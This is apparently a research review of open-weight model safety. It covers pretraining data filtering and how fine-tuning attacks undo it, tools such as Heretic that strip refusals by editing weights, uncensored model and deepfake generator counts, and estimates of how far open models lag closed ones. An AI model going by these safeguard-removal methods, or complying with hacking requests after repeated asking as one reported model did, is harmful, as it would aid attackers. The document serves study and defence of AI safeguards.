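The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers that had supplied the filter's terms. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens, or two passes through the papers. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues had tested under the name representation rerouting. The filtered models resisted tampering best in all but one of the tests.

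A test with harmless data is better evidence for the theory behind filtering. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the model could answer the biology questions again. General encyclopaedia articles are unlikely to have taught it specialised virology, so most of that knowledge must have been in the weights already. The filtered models' scores did not change.

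O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by adding false information about biological threats to the last stage of training. This brought no clear benefit, and the models' scores went up on several tests. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing the answers.

### What the "10 times" figure measures

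According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering can prevent adversarial fine-tuning "10 times more effectively" than defences added after training. The original result concerns how much fine-tuning a model withstands, not how many attacks filtering stops. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models resisted up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several countries, states more exactly that filtering made a model over ten times "more resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning".

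The number is approximate, because steps vary in size. Each step in *Deep Ignorance* processed 16 passages of text, so the full attack processed 160,000. The longest attacks in the original tests of TAR, and in the retests by Qi and colleagues, processed 64,000. By that count the new attack was only 2.5 times as large, but the earlier figures cover the full length of each attack, and some of the defences had failed well before the end. O'Brien and colleagues themselves describe the comparison with earlier papers as rough.

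Even if filtering makes an attack ten times as expensive, the attack can still be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, that one full attack from *Deep Ignorance* takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs around $50. By comparison, training each of the original models took more than 15,000 chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more.

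They think the data is the more serious obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly hazardous material might require rarer expertise. But the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public database of medical research, so part of that money went to choosing papers and writing questions. Nobody has yet measured how good an attacker's collection needs to be, and a smaller or less careful one might be enough.

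### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering controls what a model knows, but a user can also give it information. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another AI model write a difficult question about each. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when they could read the abstract along with the question. A user could supply such text by pasting it into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine.

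Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the way a model processes dangerous text, wherever the text comes from. Circuit breaking and filtering together resisted several kinds of attack better than either method alone. But no combination resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts.

This failure may matter less than it seems to. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats its contents. That argument is fair for simple questions of fact, but weaker for a more capable model that could combine several papers, spot mistakes in a procedure or adapt it to the available equipment. The experiment did not test for any of these abilities.

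### Replications on medical text

Two teams that share no authors with *Deep Ignorance* have since tested filtered language models' resistance to retraining. Both used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models contain too little information about weapons for a filter's effect to be measurable.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Besides removing whole documents, they tried removing individual tokens, so that a news article with one medical paragraph would lose only that paragraph. They measured the effect by each model's loss on medical text. For a single token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A higher loss means the model predicts medical text less well.

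Filtering worked better on larger models. An unfiltered model could have matched the medical loss of the largest document-filtered model with about 30 times less computing power. Removing tokens instead of whole documents increased that factor to more than 7,000. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

The results for retraining were less favourable to document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, the unlearning method that Deeb and Roger had also tested, while undoing token filtering took 13 times as many. The tenfold advantage in the Report therefore depends on what the filter removes, which defence it is compared with and how researchers decide that the knowledge has returned.

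Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that document filtering gave even less protection. In a model with about 1 billion weights, fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers lowered the loss on such papers to the unfiltered model's level, whereas the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. The two results are compatible because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it has learned enough facts to answer an expert's questions.

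Glarou and Jaggi then used the documents that the filter had removed. After every 50 steps of normal pre-training, which reduces the loss, they took one step that increased the loss on those documents, making the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million medical tokens an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model's loss.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pre-training |
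|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the attack take 20 times as long and barely hurt the model's performance on general text. The trend with size is encouraging, but two million tokens is still a tiny amount of training. The advantage also narrowed on actual medical questions, where the suppressed models did about as well as models with token filtering by the end of a longer attack.

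The largest model in the public experiments described here has 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion. A developer of a model that size would have to extrapolate a long way from the published trends.

### Protein models and freely available data

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for AI models of biology. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Researchers use such models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, which can help with vaccine design but might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

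Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this safeguard on models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. They trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their results on others. The effect grew with model size. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124.

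The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, and the lost performance returned. Fine-tuning the largest model cost only $47 to $79. It took three to six times as much computing power as fine-tuning a model about a fifth of the size, so the cost might become an obstacle for much larger models.

The attacker's data cost almost nothing either, because most viral protein sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. One of their results supports controls on data. When they removed only some virus families, the loss of capability was mostly limited to those families, so a model did not easily generalize to them from the rest.

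A less reassuring result came from fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded. This closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. In *Deep Ignorance*, however, training on harmless text had restored none of the filtered knowledge. General skill at interpreting mutations may carry over to viruses, even though training on Wikipedia does not restore facts about pathogens.

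The study measured how well models predict proteins, which does not directly measure their ability to cause harm. ESM-2 is also relatively poor at predicting viral proteins even when its training data is unfiltered, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

### Errors, languages and lost abilities

The experiments help to show which of the Report's practical reservations about filtering matter most.

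Labelling errors are a more serious problem than the computation needed to run the filter. *Deep Ignorance* started with more than 400 million documents, far too many for people to check, and a model may learn from the few dangerous ones that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets it to remove anything remotely suspicious, but it then discards more harmless text than a better classifier would.

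Filtering usually does the most damage to abilities closest to the material removed. When Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of their training data most related to medicine, the largest model's loss rose by 0.03 on general questions and by 0.44 on biology questions. A developer that filters out material on biological weapons should expect the model to become less useful mainly to people who work on vaccines and infectious disease. A more accurate filter cannot fully solve this problem, because the same paper can be useful for both weapons and medical research.

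Filtering remains largely untested in languages other than English. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on English web pages and drew their list of terms from English papers. Commercial models learn from text in dozens of languages, and one trained on virology texts in Chinese or Russian might pick up what an English filter removed.

### Why toxic text may be worth keeping

According to the Report, filtering works less well for narrow behaviours, and toxic language is the clearest example. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising it, which made them easier to train not to produce it.

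O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from another team, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune for harmful use than the other, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of harmful requests and compliant answers.

They suggest that filtering is suited to removing knowledge but not propensities. A fact about a pathogen is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that has never seen them will not know it. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, requires no special information, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. This explanation fits the other results, but it is still a hypothesis, and the two models had only 1.7 billion weights each.

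A model also needs to recognise a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes this harder by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens learned to do this better than the unfiltered one, refusing twice as many medical questions. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model's task was simple because it only had to tell words it had trained on from words it had not. This shortcut would not let a developer permit some medical questions and forbid others.

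### What developers have adopted

Most leading developers now do some filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. But O'Brien and colleagues looked at the public statements of several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and found that none gave precise details of what it had filtered, how much, or how it had checked the results.

The filter's contribution is unknown even for gpt-oss, the Report's main example, because OpenAI's worst-case test compared the model with other models, not with an unfiltered version of itself.

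"Safety filtering" can also mean removing other kinds of content. The developers of Beam, a language model from November 2026, removed sexual content and personal data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They left detection tailored to individual harms for future models. This kind of filter protects privacy and keeps out unwanted content, but it doesn't remove material about weapons.

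The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data filtering one of the most durable defences available but advises developers not to rely on it alone, partly because researchers have not established which training content leads to which capabilities. This is a particular problem for hacking.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could speed up cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared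 with 33% for its predecessor.

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Before filtering, the model had scored 57.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Filtering removed 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth, so the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

The filtering also probably differed from the kind that O'Brien and colleagues tested. In its announcement on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pre-training. Maier (2026) likewise concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base. If so, Moonshot most likely removed the material from the later training, and whatever K3 learned about hacking in pre-training is still in the weights. The evidence that filtered models resist retraining would then not apply, and Moonshot's test score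 does not measure such resistance.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model was still good at hacking. On three new simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

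No published experiment compares filtering out hacking material with filtering out biology material. O'Brien and colleagues labelled cybersecurity text as harmless when they trained their second filter, because they wanted it to single out biology. Still, there are good reasons to expect hacking material to be harder to filter out.

Much of what a hacker does is ordinary programming. To break into a system, a model has to read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it, use command-line tools and keep going when an approach fails. Developers most want to improve these skills because customers pay for them. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses in such skills, and fixing those weaknesses for programmers also helps attackers. A filter can remove descriptions of known attacks, but removing the skill of finding bugs would make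 the model worse at programming.

Hacking is also easier to practise. A computer can check within seconds whether a break-in worked, so a model can learn by trial and error without a collection of expert documents. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro by reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects, and some of its hacking skill may have come from practice on ordinary coding tasks. In biology, checking a result requires a laboratory experiment, which takes time, materials and trained people. An attacker who wants to restore a filtered model's knowledge of pathogens therefore depends on written sources. The scarcity of good sources is the main protection that filtering offers, and that protection may hardly exist for hacking.

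## What has been observed after models were released

Model-sharing websites give some evidence of what people have done with released weights, beyond what the retraining and filtering experiments showed was possible. Researchers have counted tens of thousands of image generators built to imitate real people, and thousands of language models that uploaders had modified to stop refusing requests. Finding out what people use these models for is much harder, because developers receive no record of how a model is used on a private computer.

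### Why nobody can undo a release

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a language model and learns a week later that it gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines. Events usually take this course:

1. People download the weights. Their copies work without contacting the developer, who cannot switch them off and often doesn't know who has them.
2. They copy the files to other computers and backup drives, as they would any other file.
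3. Some of them upload the files to other accounts or websites. If the developer deletes the original page, these copies stay where they are.
4. Others change the model. They fine-tune it, merge it with another model, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely so that it runs on a laptop. Each result is a new file, often with a new name, so a search for exact duplicates of the original will miss it.
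5. The developer publishes a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a company which builds a product on an open-weight model inherits its flaws, and that the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will install an update. A careful company probably will, but someone who wants the dangerous advice will keep the old version. Casper and colleagues add that a model may pass through many hands in several countries, so it is hard to establish who is responsible for a harmful version.

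The same permanence attracts many legitimate users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists it among the benefits of open weights, because a business that relies on such a model knows the provider cannot alter or discontinue it.

Removing a model from the main hosting platforms still hinders casual users. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher made by fine-tuning an open-weight language model on posts from a notoriously offensive section of the message board 4chan. Hugging Face later disabled access to it. The case shows that a platform can stop distributing a model, but not how many people then gave up or found a copy elsewhere.

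### Image generators that imitate real people

The best-documented misuse of open-weight models involves images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied image generators that people had fine-tuned to produce realistic images of particular individuals. Most were on Civitai, a site where people share image generators and label them with tags. The researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

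About 80% of the models also had the tag for low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and can also remove a language model's refusals. Some uploaders said they needed only 20 pictures of the person. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,100 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

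Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an open-weight image generator called Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Flux clearly contributed to the increase, since by December 44.3% of the new low-rank versions of it on Civitai were designed to depict identifiable people. A few users were responsible for much of the supply. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, one had uploaded 975, while about half had uploaded only one.

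Hawkins and colleagues then looked more closely at 15,349 versions of Flux and of Stable Diffusion, an older family of open-weight image generators. They judged from the names and descriptions that more than 2,000 of these versions were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. They found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

| Platform | Stable Diffusion versions examined | Made to depict real people | Flux versions examined | Made to depict real people |
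|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) |
| Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

The difference between the two sites is some evidence that a platform's rules matter. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban models that could produce them. But the sites attract different users, and the researchers used different criteria to exclude rarely downloaded models from each.

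Civitai was stricter about sexual imagery of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse imagery and removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on either site that were designed to make photorealistic images of minors. This is better evidence than GPT-4chan for the Report's view that platforms can hinder casual users, but it doesn't cover models that people exchange privately.

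The study could not measure how many harmful pictures these models produced. The researchers chose not to generate any, for ethical reasons, and a single download might lead to thousands of images or none. They inferred the models' purpose partly from tags such as "sexy", which 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had. Uploaders had reason to avoid more explicit labels, which could draw attention to a breach of the site's rules.

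Other surveys that Hawkins and colleagues cite do measure harm. In the United States, 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and in the United Kingdom, 13% of teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. Neither figure is broken down by the software used to make the images, so the surveys and download counts are not enough to determine what share of the harm came from open-weight models.

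Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating artificial sexual abuse images of children. They cite Hawkins's study and a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds this material online and works to have it removed. The claim must rest mostly on the charity's report, since Hawkins and colleagues found no models built for this purpose. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also cites the charity's report, so the update and Casper and colleagues' paper rely partly on the same evidence.

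The people who made the deepfake generators trained an existing image generator on a new face and ran it without the output filters that block many such pictures on closed services. Unlike the retraining experiments on language models, this mostly did not require overcoming a model's refusals.

### Language models with their refusals removed

Many people also share language models that will answer requests the original model would refuse. They usually call these models "uncensored". To find out how many there were, the security research company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results. About 30% turned out to be irrelevant. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight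 Models* (2026), the rest consisted of:

- 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards
- 8,164 compressed copies, in formats that are easier to run on ordinary computers
- 547 models that combined an uncensored model with another one
- 178 malicious datasets

There were about 2.4 compressed copies for every original on average, but the number varied widely. Other people had made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each, so many other models must have had fewer than two, and some perhaps none. Taking down an original could still work if it had no copies.

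10a Labs argues that the compressed copies keep uncensored models available after a platform removes the originals. Three accounts had made 52% of these copies. The claim was partly tested when one of those accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had published, after the company finished collecting data. The company says these models still circulate in other copies, which is plausible, but it does not report how many of the 936 it could still find.

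Because of this concentration, platforms could reach far more copies by acting against a few large redistributors than by pursuing individual producers, at least until others took over the redistributors' role. More than 1,000 accounts had produced original uncensored models, and 61% of them had published only one, so pursuing each account would take a lot of work.

Producing uncensored models has become easier. Until late 2025, people who wanted to remove a model's refusals had to fine-tune it or know enough about its internal workings to find and suppress the activity associated with refusing. A free tool called Heretic then automated the second method, which edits the weights and needs no harmful training examples. Uploaders produced about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Heretic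 accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026.

Most of these models are far from the frontier. The most common size was 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop. The label "uncensored" doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. 10a Labs summarises an earlier survey by Sokhansanj (2025), who profiled 8,608 uncensored models and found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Another survey, by Lin and colleagues (2025), identified about 11,000. The surveys found thousands of models, but their totals are not directly comparable because the researchers used different search methods and did not all count copies in the same way.

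#### What people build with them

To study how people use uncensored models, 10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that included or recommended one. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Of all the applications, 37% were general chatbots and 16% were cybersecurity tools, which both defenders and attackers can use.

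New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before Heretic appeared and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program that lets people install and run a model with one command. Convenience therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of uncensored models available.

These figures have several weaknesses. GPT-5 classified everything in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The company counted pages on Hugging Face, not distinct sets of weights, and did not search Chinese hosting sites or private servers. The figures also don't show whether anyone used the malicious programs that were published. The 1,643 applications together had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of seven each, so most had attracted little public interest.

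Some of the demand for uncensored models is openly commercial. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a model by the French developer Mistral and reported that this version refused only 2.2% of requests. Other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face.

### Biological tools that never had safeguards

Many specialised biological models have no safeguards to remove. Bengio and colleagues report in their section on biological and chemical risks that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any form of safeguard. This figure comes from a single study, and it does not show that the other 97% are dangerous, because some may have little potential for harm. A tool's safeguard may also not work, and the Report says that many of the safeguards proposed for biological tools have not been thoroughly tested.

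In a second study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers judged that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. So about 14% of the best tools (0.23 × 0.615) had high potential for misuse and were available to anyone. The researchers rated the tools' potential for misuse and did not report any actual misuse.

### What developers disclose

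Developers could reduce some of these problems before release, but few say much about doing so. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely used families of language models. Of the organisations that had released a model in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and chose the most popular model from each. They also examined six image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The table shows how many models had documentation mentioning each kind of safety measure.

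| Safety measure | Language models (of 10) | Image and video generators (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace the model's origin and later versions | 0 | 0 |

Only gpt-oss had tampering tests. Even the top row overstates what developers disclosed about safety filtering. Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences in the reports for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and only IBM gave it its own section. Some of the descriptions concerned data used after pre-training, where filtering probably does less to make a model resistant to tampering. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and three other language models did not mention safety filtering.

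Casper and colleagues say that companies that don't describe these methods may still use them, or may avoid them because no effective version exists yet. The second explanation is reasonable for tamper-resistant training, which has performed poorly in independent tests. It is less convincing for testing, because researchers with modest budgets have fine-tuned these models and measured the results. The survey also left out external filters, which Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA had published for use with their models.

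The final version of the paper appeared in March 2026, but its survey covers models that were popular in October 2025. Thinking Machines' disclosures about testing and Moonshot's disclosures about filtering came later.

Tests by AISI suggest that some released models will help with hacking even when no one has tampered with their safeguards. When the institute measured the hacking ability of recent open-weight models in 2026, the safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly ones that involved working out how a compiled program functions, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

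### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A weakly protected model is more worrying if it is also highly capable. The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long defenders have before an ability found only in closed models becomes available without a provider's controls. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score.

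More recent estimates of how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones are mostly shorter. Epoch AI has updated its own figure, and AISI has measured the lag in hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 separate tests. The latest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

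| Source | What was compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Combined index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
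| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

Another analysis by Epoch AI put the average lag at three months and described the gap as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. It used the same index as the Report, so much of the difference must come from how the analysts calculated the lag and which models they included. These estimates therefore don't show that the lag fell from a year to four months in 2026.

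AISI offers a better comparison over time because it ran similar tests in both years. It found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the newer ones. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

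The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks. In one of them, breaking into a company's systems requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude model. AISI gives the network results less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

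A single release can change how open-weight models compare with closed ones within months. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in October and roughly matched a closed model from June on AISI's new simulated networks.

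Open-weight models look several months more advanced on tests with public questions than on private tests. Their developers may have tuned them to well-known tests, or the training data may have included the questions. If so, the estimates from private tests are more accurate.

The faster closed models improve, the larger the difference in ability that a given lag in months represents. Mozilla calculated that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source AI, also found that the task length for open-weight models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. That would close the gap if it continued, but one or two releases can change such trends.

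Models behind the frontier can still be capable enough to pose a risk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, used security fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks for six versions of it. Programmers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the update. Researchers ran this test, so it is evidence of ability and not of misuse.

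### Why an absence of known cases is weak evidence

Some providers of closed models publish reports on the misuse they detect. Bengio and colleagues rely partly on these reports when they say that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. Nobody can compile similar reports for models that people run offline. Known incidents will therefore involve closed models disproportionately, so counting them cannot show which kind of model people misuse more.

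It is often impossible to tell from the harm itself whether an open-weight model was used. A bank customer who receives a fraudulent email cannot tell whether an open-weight model, a closed model or a person wrote it. Deepfakes are easier to notice because people circulate the pictures, and the models that make them often have the victim's name in the title. This may be why there is much better evidence on deepfake images than on fraud or hacking, regardless of which causes more harm.

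Finding no cases might be only weak evidence that criminals haven't used open-weight models in serious attacks, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose they had used the models in ten such attacks, and investigators had a 5% chance of tracing each attack to the model, independently of the others. The chance that investigators would trace none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If there had been no attacks, they would be certain to find none, so finding none is only about 1.7 times as likely without attacks as with ten. If investigators had a 50% chance of tracing each attack, they would miss all ten less than once in a thousand times, so finding no cases would be much more reassuring.

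Counts of modified models can overstate harm. People download uncensored models to write fiction, to do security research or out of curiosity, and one person may download dozens. The number of victims cannot be calculated from the 15 million downloads of deepfake generators or the thousands of uncensored language models.

Better ways of tracing models would help. Developers can hide an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in a model's weights. But Casper and colleagues report that existing watermarks can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging, changes that people on these sites make every day. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one model descends from the other, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons and would still miss any copy that was never uploaded.

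## Weighing added risk against the benefits of release

Developers and governments have to decide about releases without knowing how often people misuse open-weight models. Many of them start from marginal risk, which is the result of a subtraction:

marginal risk = R(with release) − R(without release)

The second term is the baseline, the risk that would exist if the model had not been released. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopaedia article about a dangerous virus may have a marginal risk close to zero, because anyone could already read the article. Nobody can observe the baseline once the model is out, and analysts disagree about what to include in it. They also have to compare the marginal risk with benefits that few people have measured.

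### Six steps for estimating the added risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) divided the estimate of added risk into six steps based on threat modelling in computer security. The cases they worked through included sexual images made by altering pictures of someone without their consent.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and their resources. Here they are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who target public figures and people they know.
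2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and later face-swapping software. One Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals between them. The software itself was already widespread and ran on ordinary computers.
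4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** People can fine-tune an open image generator to depict one particular person. Once they share the result, others can use it with much less skill than Photoshop requires. Closed image generators have guardrails against this, while users of open ones can easily get round them.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Platforms can still act against versions made for this purpose and against the pictures.
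6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Models that are already out will remain in use even if later ones have strong safeguards, and the misuse may move to smaller or encrypted platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. The later study of deepfake generators on Civitai supports the fourth step, though it counted models rather than victims.

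The researchers followed the same steps and estimated that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had programs that did this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had succeeded with an open model. The provider of a closed model would also find it hard to tell a criminal's search from a security team's. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems.

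The 2024 estimate assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are less secure now that an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has roughly matched a closed model from June 2026 on simulated networks. A new estimate might still be low if defenders have gained as much as attackers, but that can't be determined from the 2024 estimate.

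Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six of them. They stressed that an incomplete study may be correct in what it covers. The retraining experiments on language models may likewise be correct but are incomplete, since they covered part of the fourth step and didn't examine what attackers could already do or how defenders would respond.

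The method offers no way to weigh risks against benefits, leaves out the downsides of withholding a model, and covers only the kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

### What experts and the US government concluded in 2024

In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, brought together specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society who had disagreed about open models. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) set out seven points on which the 18 participants agreed and 17 questions that remained open. They wrote that release decisions should depend on marginal risks and benefits, and that companies should test more capable models more rigorously.

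The group also wrote that it lacked "compelling evidence" that any major AI company had released an open model it clearly shouldn't have, but called this judgement tentative. The judgement can be true despite the finding on sexual imagery, because an image generator can cause serious harm and still have benefits that some people think outweigh it. The group treated small models, including those designed for harm, as a separate and neglected problem.

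For the most capable models, Bateman and colleagues favoured "precautionary friction", such as releasing a model gradually or giving selected outsiders early access. They did not set a threshold. Because the information is always incomplete, they considered the final decision a value judgement that depends on how much risk the decision-makers will accept.

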